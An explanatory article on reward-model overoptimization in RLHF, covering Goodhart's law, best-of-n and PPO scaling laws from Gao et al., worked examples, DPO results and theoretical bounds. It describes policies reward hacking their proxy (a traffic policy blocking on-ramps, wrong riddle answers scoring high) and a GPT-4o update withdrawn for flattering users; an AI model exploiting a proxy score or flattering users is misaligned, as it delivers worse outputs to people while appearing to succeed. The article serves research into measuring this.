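# Reward-model overoptimization as a measured case of hidden value divergence

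## Reward models, optimization pressure and hidden errors

A reward model is a neural network that scores a system's outputs by how much people would prefer them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human comparisons of the form "this answer is better than that one", then adjust a language model so that its answers score higher. In moderation, this works. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%.

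A reward model's score is a prediction of what people want, and optimization acts on that prediction. With enough optimization, the score can keep climbing while the quality of the outputs stalls and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this overoptimization and fits curves to how it progresses. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. It interests people who worry about more capable AI systems because researchers can measure how a learned proxy for human preferences looks right under light optimization but turns out wrong under heavier optimization.

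The proxy reward is the score that experimenters optimize. No experiment directly observes people's intended preferences, meaning what they want from the outputs. Experimenters therefore check their results against a gold reward, a trusted score that they never optimize directly and that is itself a stand-in for those preferences.

### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on human choices between two outputs for the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

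To turn such choices into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward model's score. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The network is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

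Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding five points to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing on its own. More important for overoptimization, the data constrain those differences only among outputs like the ones people compared. For other outputs, the network extrapolates from the features that distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones, and a single pair seldom shows which features those were. The Ramaphosa answer was right, but it was also longer and more cautious, so a score that rewards length or a closing caveat fits this pair as well as one that rewards correctness. Thousands more pairs will resolve most of these ambiguities, but not necessarily for kinds of output that labelers never saw.

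### Two ways of using the score

The policy is the language model whose outputs the reward model scores, and the starting policy is that model before any optimization. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n outputs from the policy for the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. At n = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and a larger n selects more strongly for high scores.

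Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces a batch of outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The next batch comes from the shifted policy, so the changes build on one another. Both OpenAI teams used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for distance from the starting policy, giving the objective

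maximize (expected r) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the new policy, π₀ the starting one, and λ the weight of the penalty. They gave two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those that the reward model saw in training. The second reason already concedes that the score deserves less trust further out.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) derives the exact solution to this problem for readers in economics, a policy in which π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ). The policy weights each output's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and lowering λ makes that factor grow faster. A larger n, a smaller λ and more training steps all raise optimization pressure, which is how strongly outputs are selected for proxy reward.

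### Measuring how far the outputs have moved

The KL in the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs from the optimized distribution, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output is than it was before optimization. It is measured in nats.

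For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no knowledge of the outputs at all. Give each output its rank under the reward model as a number u between 0 and 1, so that ordinary sampling spreads u evenly. The highest of n draws then has density n·u^(n−1). Its average log-ratio to the even spread is log n + (n−1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u under that density is −1/n. Hence

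KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

This comes to about 0.64 nats at n = 4, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. Because of the logarithm, going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples adds only about four nats. The changes in probability are still large. At 5.9 nats, the selected outputs are on a geometric average about 370 times more likely than under the starting policy, and at 10 nats about 22,000 times.

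Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, which earlier work had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also lists it as a bound. The derivation assumes that the n draws are all different. If a policy has only two equally likely answers, the most best-of-n can do is always select the same one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, for any n. The formula is close for long outputs that almost never repeat.

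A more serious limit of KL divergence is that it doesn't reliably compare optimization pressure across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increases KL far more than best-of-n does for the same gain in proxy reward, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. A policy can change in ways that don't affect its proxy reward, which increases KL without adding optimization. KL works well within one method, but the gain in proxy reward is a better, though imperfect, measure for comparing methods.

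### Latent errors

The proxy and people's intended preferences can be treated as two scoring rules for the same outputs. The proxy has a latent error if the two rules agree well on the outputs that a weak optimizer selects but disagree on those that a stronger optimizer selects. The stronger optimizer leaves the rules unchanged but changes how often the outputs they disagree on turn up. An error is therefore latent only relative to a particular policy and amount of optimization. The same error can be latent at n = 4 and obvious at n = 64, or obvious from the start for a different policy that routinely produces outputs on which the rules disagree.

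Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) provide the closest formal counterpart in *Correlated Proxies*. They define a proxy as a score that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy produces. They put no limit on how far the two may diverge in situations and actions which that policy rarely or never produces. Their plainest illustration is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two go together in normal driving, but a policy optimized for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic ran freely while the cars on the ramp never moved. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so records of ordinary driving would have contained no evidence that speed was the wrong thing to reward.

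Laidlaw and colleagues checked for this pattern in five settings, including RLHF. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without restraint reduced the true reward below its starting value. Most of these settings were already known examples of reward hacking, so the result supports the definition but doesn't show how common the pattern is.

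### An example with three answers

Gans gives an example small enough to work by hand. A policy has three possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature, which answer C has a lot of. C is the worst answer but has the highest score, 0.02 above A's. Gans calculates that the expected true value at the start is 0.743 and notes that the proxy score and true value are positively correlated there. Gans then shows that reinforcement learning with a vanishing penalty ends at C, which has a true value of 0.4.

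Gans does not apply best-of-n, but the calculation is short. Best-of-n selects C whenever at least one of the n draws is C, which has probability 1 − 0.98^n. It selects B only if every draw is B, which has probability 0.49^n, and it selects A in all other cases. The expected true value is 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.98^n − 0.3 · 0.49^n. Of the figures in the next table, Gans published only the starting value of 0.743. The rest are calculated from his numbers.

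| n | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value | Correlation of proxy and truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | +0.88 |
| 4 | 0.865 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.613 | 0.844 | +0.26 |
| 16 | 0.724 | 0.000 | 0.276 | 0.626 | 0.762 | −1.00 |
| 64 | 0.274 | 0.000 | 0.726 | 0.635 | 0.537 | −1.00 |

Proxy reward rises throughout the table, but true value peaks at n = 4 and then falls. The early gain comes from discarding B, which the proxy rightly scores below A, and nearly all of that gain comes in the first few draws. The probability of C keeps rising slowly as n increases. From n = 5 onward the policy is in overoptimization, where more proxy reward comes with less true value. Laidlaw and colleagues reserve "reward hacking" for a policy that ends up worse than the one it started from, and by that stricter definition,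 the threshold is n = 19.

The last column gives the correlation among the outputs selected at each n. At n = 1 it is +0.88, and the proxy correctly ranks two different answers drawn from the starting policy about 92% of the time. By n = 4, where the average looks best, most of that agreement is gone, because the easy comparisons with B have dropped out and the remaining ones are mostly between A and C.

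Reinforcement learning follows the same pattern. Putting Gans's numbers into his formula for the optimal policy gives an expected true value of 0.862 at λ = 0.035, 0.784 at λ = 0.01 and 0.555 at λ = 0.005 (again by arithmetic). The link with correlation is exact here, because differentiating the formula shows that, as 1/λ grows, expected true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance of proxy and true value among the policy's current outputs. Expected true value peaks where that covariance reaches zero.

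The example makes the error relatively easy to find, because C is not very rare. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons. A set of that size drawn from this policy would include about 2,500 pairs comparing C with another answer, plenty for a reward model to learn that C is bad. If C instead had a starting probability of one in 100,000, it would appear about once in the whole set, and best-of-60,000 would still select it about 45% of the time.

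### Noise, visible bias and overfitting

Human labels are noisy. In the summarization project, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Random disagreement of this kind does limited damage. If people flip their choices by chance, the observed win rate of the better answer moves toward one half but not past it, so the fitted scores move closer together but keep their order. Collecting more labels averages out this noise, but it corrects a latent error only as fast as the new labels cover the rare outputs where the error appears.

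Gao and colleagues generated their labels with a gold reward model and always marked the output with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no random noise. Overoptimization still occurred, which shows that noise is not necessary for it. Noise may still contribute, because when there are few labels, the trained network can learn a chance mistake, which then becomes a fixed error.

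Other errors show in ordinary outputs, where people can find them by looking. Stiennon and colleagues noticed that their optimized models wrote longer summaries. They found that length explained about a third of the feedback-trained model's improvement over the imitation-trained model at 6.7 billion parameters, and they reported results with length held fixed. In an earlier project, labelers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. The labels did not match what the researchers intended, and this was visible without strong optimization. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out such mismatches because it treats the gold score as the truth. A latent error can be in the network's imitation of the labels or in the labels themselves.

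In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does better on the proxy even for prompts it has never seen, while the proxy diverges from what users want. He concludes that the problem is measurement, not generalization. This is right about the policy, but the reward model often fails to generalize from the outputs people ranked to those that optimization later produces, and this failure causes many hidden errors.

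### What the starting point leaves open

If C scored 0.61 instead of 0.64 in Gans's example, it would rank just below A instead of just above it. At n = 1, the expected true value would still be 0.743, and the correlation between proxy and truth would rise from 0.88 to 0.91, a difference that few evaluations would pick up. At n = 64, the expected true value would rise from 0.54 to 0.90 (arithmetic, as above). Two reward models that look almost the same on ordinary outputs can therefore lead to opposite results under optimization pressure. The difference here comes from the order of two scores, one of them for an answthat appears once in fifty draws.

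This is easy to foresee with three answers and a column of true values, but developers have no such column. Lambert recounts how OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it on April 28 because the model would endorse nearly anything users told it. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, and users in trial comparisons had preferred it. Some expert testers had said that it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked flattery. The case doesn't isolate the effect of optimization pressure, because the make-up of the reward, which included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, also mattered. Still, OpenAI faced the same two questions as anyone who optimizes against a learned score. Which errors does greater pressure expose, and could someone who had measured only at low pressure have foreseen them?

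## How gold reward rises and then falls in the 2022 experiment

Gans could draw his curve because he had written down the true value of every answer. Fitting a curve for a real language model requires precisely judging outputs optimized against many reward models, at many levels of optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues considered human labels too expensive for this, because the differences are small and a fitted curve needs many points. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could score any output by running the model.

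### A reward model in place of people

The 2022 experiment used the same set-up as InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions. The prompts were instructions for a broad range of language tasks. Every policy started as a GPT-3 model trained to imitate human-written responses, and the gold reward model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model.

The policy first wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model's scores determined which response counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held out a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because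 those models did little better than chance.

Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores to make the starting policy average 0. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 0.5 means half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from before the paper, describes how to estimate the average gold score of best-of-n for every n up to N from a single set of N outputs, without drawing a new batch for each n. The method ranks the outputs by proxy reward and considers every possible subset of size n. The output ranked i-th from the bottom has the highest proxy reward in a random subset with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the gold scores with these probabilities as weights gives an unbiased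 estimate.

The paper includes the answers that best-of-n selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | A remark that things with holes are for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
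| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer appears at n = 10, and more sampling replaces it with wrong answers that have much higher proxy scores. But gold reward on this prompt fluctuates, and it ends higher than it was for the sponge answer. Gao and colleagues note that single questions don't follow a clean trend. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

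### The two laws

On average, gold reward rises, levels off and falls, while proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They used the root because KL behaves like a squared distance. Changing a coin's chance of heads from 50% to 51% gives a KL divergence of about 0.0002 nats, and changing it to 52% gives about 0.0008, so doubling the shift quadruples the KL. In their reinforcement-learning runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

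For best-of-n, they found that this formula fits the gold reward R:

R(d) = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning, they found

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method and may differ from one proxy to the next. In both laws, α describes a gain in proportion to distance and β describes a loss that eats into it as d grows. (Gao and colleagues also tie the two coefficients to different kinds of proxy error.)

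The best-of-n law is a parabola with slope α − 2βd. Gold reward peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/2β, and its value there is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives the maximum score as α/2β, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Gold reward returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented for illustration, gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats. Best-of-n reaches 4 nats at about n = 147. Gold reward falls back to zero at 16 nats.

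| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Best-of-4 sampling already achieves nearly two thirds of the largest gain in gold reward possible with this proxy. Gold reward changes little near its peak, and going from 147 samples to 1,000 loses only 5% of the gain. By 60,000 samples, gold reward has fallen back to roughly the best-of-4 level.

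The reinforcement-learning law has slope α − β − β log d, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gold reward peaks there, at a height of β times that distance. It returns to its starting level at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the peak distance and about 7.4 times the peak KL, so the fall is more drawn out than under best-of-n. For example, with the invented values α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the peak is 1.01, almost the same as in the table, but it comes at 16 nats, and gold reward doesn't return to zero until about 120 nats.

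Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying them on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later explained part of the shape in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They study a model in which the gold scores of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy within K nats of the starting one can raise the average gold score by more than σ√(2K), however good its proxy. This limit is linear in d, like the α term.

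In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a policy that exactly solves the penalized problem, the gain in the optimized reward equals the penalty weight λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. They conclude that this disproves square-root scaling. It does disprove it as a universal law, but for normally distributed scores their formula gives exactly σ√(2K), so the square root should describe the early gain well wherever scores are roughly bell-shaped. Neither this formula nor the ceiling explains the downturn in the 2022 curves, which requires the proxy to diverge from the gold reward.

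### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons to isolate the effect of reward-model size. Larger proxies gave higher gold reward, and their coefficients changed smoothly with size. Under best-of-n, both α and β followed roughly logarithmic trends, so a tenfold increase in proxy size shifts each coefficient by about the same amount at any point in the tested range. Under reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for all sizes, with only β falling as the proxies grew.

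With α fixed, a modest fall in β moves the reinforcement-learning peak a long way, because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. In the invented case, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16 nats to 55 and raises its height from 1.01 to 1.48. These trends were regular enough that Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes. Because of the same regularity, they saw larger proxies postpone overoptimization but found no size within this range at which it abruptly went away.

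Gao and colleagues held the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons used to train it. More data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but α and β changed less regularly with data than with size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely improved on chance.

To test whether the small training sets simply gave the network too few updates, Gao and colleagues ran four passes over 2,000 comparisons, which takes as many updates as one pass over 8,000. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Averaged across proxy sizes, one pass over 2,000 comparisons reached 0.686, four passes reached 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 reached 0.655. The repeated passes did not improve gold reward either, so the proxies needed more distinct comparisons rather than more updates. Larger proxies did not cross the threshold much earlier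 than small ones, a result that Gao and colleagues distrusted because it contradicted other findings inside OpenAI.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tests the hypothesis that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them. The best-of-n results at n = 1,000 provide only weak evidence for this.

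Aouad and colleagues later looked for the missing law relating gold reward to the amount of data. They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they took the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so even a large increase in data raises it only a little. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 11%.

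The theory also gives a rule for how far to optimize. The KL budget should grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. With a smaller budget, the policy improves less than it could, while a larger budget risks overoptimization.

The exact shape of the data law is less certain than their fits suggest. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M fitted that proxy slightly better. The tests favored the square root more clearly for the larger proxies. All the curves rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The fit is close from 600 comparisons upward, which makes a threshold at 2,000 unlikely in these data, so the 2022 threshold may be specific to the models or training procedure used then. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. They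 used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates ideal reinforcement learning, so their law is untested for PPO.

### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and again against a 3-billion-parameter one. The 6B policy started with higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, although a larger policy might be expected to find a proxy's errors sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which indicates how far a policy is exploiting the proxy, was also nearly the same.

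Gao and colleagues found this surprising. They suggest that reinforcement learning with a reward model may work like Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior. On that view, a larger policy is a better model of how people write, and the reward model shifts it about as much as it shifts a smaller one. They describe their exploration as brief, and they compared only two policy sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

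*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a different result for policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained with language models as reward models. When the reward models reasoned before judging, the 8B policy reached the highest peak but began to decline earliest, around training step 130. The 4B policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the recorded run. When the reward models answered without reasoning first, larger policies scored higher across all the sizes tested.

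One result measures the peak in KL and the other in training steps, so they don't directly contradict each other. A policy that moves further per step would peak at an earlier step even if its peak KL were the same. In the 2022 runs, however, the 6B policy had moved less far than the 1.2B policy after the same number of steps, so this explanation would require the relation between policy size and distance moved to have reversed in the newer runs. According to the newer paper, its curves do not identify a mechanism. One pair of GPT-3 models is too little evidence to safely extend the 2022 finding to much larger policies or to reward models that reason.

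### What the KL penalty did

Most of the 2022 runs had no penalty for distance from the starting policy. In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each.

The penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL. A heavier penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, which is an earlier point on the same curve, and stopping an unpenalized run sooner would have reached the same point. Penalized runs did have higher proxy reward at a given KL, so the penalty would have looked like an improvement if judged by proxy reward alone, but it only widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

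Gao and coauthors had less confidence in this finding than in any of their others. They warn in the paper that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. Posting as leogao in replies to readers of an online summary, Gao said that the effect had not appeared under some other settings, although it had recurred in other environments.

One of those readers found the result odd. If the penalized and unpenalized policies earn different proxy rewards at the same KL, they must be different policies that happen to earn the same gold reward. The reader argued that this match has to break down as proxies improve, because with a proxy close to the gold model, higher proxy reward at the same KL would also mean higher gold reward. leogao had no firm explanation but guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL and that the extra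 steps exploit the proxy in some further way, an effect that might vanish with good enough reward models.

PPO already limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions. Gao and colleagues observed that this indirect limit seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit penalty did, but could not say why. They therefore measured the effect of adding a penalty to an algorithm that already restrains the policy.

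### Why KL misleads across methods

Gold reward peaks at a larger KL distance under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, and then falls more slowly. This makes reinforcement learning look much safer when reward is plotted against KL, but its proxy reward also rises more slowly, so the policy is optimized less per nat.

The rest of the movement comes from changes that earn no reward. Suppose training leads the policy to open every answer with a phrase that the starting policy used 1% of the time, and the phrase doesn't affect either reward model's score. If nothing else changes, this habit adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, of KL. Best-of-n would need about 270 samples to move as far, and all of that movement would come from selection for proxy reward. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL.

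Before the paper, OpenAI had warned that "not all nats are equal". In tasks such as summarization, its researchers could typically use reinforcement learning to reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n sampling reaches the same KL when n is about 60,000.

Newer measurements suggest that much of the KL divergence produced by reinforcement learning does not increase reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the largest possible reward gain at each KL and compared methods against that limit on a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit throughout, while PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm, stayed well below it. At a KL of 10 nats, a policy trained with PPO has therefore been optimized less for reward than one produced by best-of-n.

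The true reward gained for a given amount of KL varies even within reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that policies typically reach the same true reward with less KL when the reward model is more accurate. Two PPO runs with the same KL but different proxies may therefore have made different amounts of progress toward what people want.

Gao and colleagues got a closer match between reinforcement learning and best-of-n by plotting gold reward against proxy reward. Both methods select for proxy reward, so neutral changes, such as a different opening phrase, don't move a policy along that axis. The resulting curves are similar but not identical. Early in training, reinforcement learning needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward. The same proxy reward can therefore correspond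 to different outputs, depending on how the policy reached it.

### Where the fits stop

The reinforcement-learning law cannot be right near the starting policy. Its slope contains −β log d, which grows without limit as d approaches zero, so the law implies that gold reward initially rises at an infinite rate. That is impossible in the model of Aouad and colleagues, where the gain can never exceed σ√2 times d. The practical error is small, because with the invented coefficients above and σ = 1, the law exceeds this limit only below about 0.0015 nats.

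Gao and colleagues knew this and tried alternatives with a finite slope. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) made extrapolation substantially worse. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), needs a third coefficient, and its best fits had a small γ, which brings it close to the logarithmic form anyway. They kept the logarithm, and the conference version of the paper adds that they chose this form after seeing all the reinforcement-learning data. The best-of-n form has stronger support because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 before testing it up to 60,000.

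Past the peak, both laws predict that gold reward falls forever. But if a prompt has a finite number of possible answers, the real best-of-n curve must eventually level off. As n grows, best-of-n settles on the answer with the highest proxy reward, which has a fixed gold score. The parabola therefore describes only the range that Gao and colleagues measured.

The 2022 experiment did not yield a satisfactory formula for proxy reward. Proxy reward seemed to become roughly linear in d eventually, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n data poorly, and extrapolations to higher KL underestimated it for both methods. The 2022 laws therefore describe gold reward better than proxy reward, although developers can usually measure only proxy reward.

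Gao and colleagues worked in one environment, though they saw visually similar results in WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports reproducing the result with open models, using a reward model trained on human preferences as gold. The trends with proxy size and data size were similar. However, the researchers had to add 25% noise to the labels before the best-of-n decline was visible with a feasible number of samples. PPO could optimize the proxy further, and overoptimization increased as it did.

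The largest reservation concerns the gold model. Gao and colleagues state in the conference version that their method can only give a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. The proxy and gold models share an architecture, and the experiment cannot detect errors they have in common, because the gold model also gives the policy a higher score for exploiting them. In the riddle example, the gold model scored the wrong answer, the pothole, at 0.55 (n = 30,000) and the right answer, the sponge, at 0.48 (n = 10), so the experiment counts the wrong answer as an improvement.

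The design also leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. In the online summary, leogao suggests that most of the difficulty of choosing the right objective for an AI system plausibly lies in this mismatch.

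## Measurements with human judges, checkable answers and newer models

Human judges and answer keys are less likely than a second reward model to share the proxy's errors, so they are a better test of whether the 2022 curves hold outside the synthetic set-up.

### People and answer keys

Stiennon and colleagues had already run a version of this test with human judges in 2020. They used PPO to train summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different weight on the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, the labelers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy at a KL divergence of 250, whereas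 the largest n they tried with best-of-n, 2,048, gives only 6.6 nats.

Their best-of-n runs compared three learned reward models with ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by its overlap with a reference summary. When summaries were selected by ROUGE, their quality as judged by labelers peaked sooner and at a much lower level, then fell much faster. Overoptimization therefore also occurs with scores that aren't learned. ROUGE also became a less accurate measure of quality as the policies improved, even though these policies were optimized for a different score. It matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time when they compared summaries from an imitation-trained model, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, for summaries from the model trained on human feedback. The learned reward models still matched labelers' preferences 62% of the time on the latter.

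Math problems can be checked against an answer key, without human judgment. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) uses a 6-billion-parameter verifier as the proxy, a network that ranks proposed solutions to a problem. With best-of-n, accuracy rose until n reached 400 (about 5 nats), then began to fall. The paper attributes the fall to longer searches being more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier ranks highly. Most of its experiments used n = 100, which already captured most of the gain. At that setting, taking a majority vote among the three to five top-ranked solutions gave higher accuracy than using the top-ranked solution alone.

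Neither experiment produced a fitted law, but in both the decline appeared without a gold model.

### Policies trained directly on comparisons

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes the formula for the optimal policy that Gans derives and solves it for the score:

r(y) = λ · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt.

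The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(λ · log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − λ · log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))).

Training adjusts the policy to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula. The policy acts as its own reward model and does not have to generate outputs for another network to score. One might expect this to prevent overoptimization, since the policy has no separate score to exploit.

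Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found the same hump with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic loss with a quadratic and a hinge loss. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, with seven values of λ for each method. As an independent check, GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With a loose KL constraint, most of the 6.9B runs they tracked during training performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

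Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law, d(α − β log d), fits these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n law, fits about equally well. The data therefore confirm the rise and fall in win rates and the use of d rather than KL, but they don't favor either 2022 formula.

Model size mattered more than policy size did in the 2022 experiments. The 1B model began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9B model held up better and showed little or no decline under IPO. This is consistent with the earlier finding that larger policies peak at about the same KL, because a larger DPO model is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models also postponed the decline in 2022.

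The training statistics were poor predictors of a policy's win rate. For DPO and SLiC, win rate had almost no relation to how accurately the policy's implied scores predicted people's choices. For IPO, the relation was weak across model sizes and absent among models of the same size.

### How much optimization a set of comparisons supports

Aouad and colleagues base their rule for the KL budget on the same model of independent, normally distributed gold scores as their σ√(2K) ceiling. In the full model, each response suits a given prompt with probability p. If the policy can use M comparisons and move K nats, its expected gain in gold reward satisfies

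gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives one limit from the KL budget and another from the data. The KL limit rests on a general inequality. For any quantity f and distributions P and Q, the average of f under P is at most KL(P ‖ Q) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Take P as the optimized policy, Q as the starting policy, and f as t times the amount by which the gold score exceeds its mean, for any positive t. The starting policy chooses without knowing the scores, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, a property of the normal distribution. Dividing by t gives

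gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

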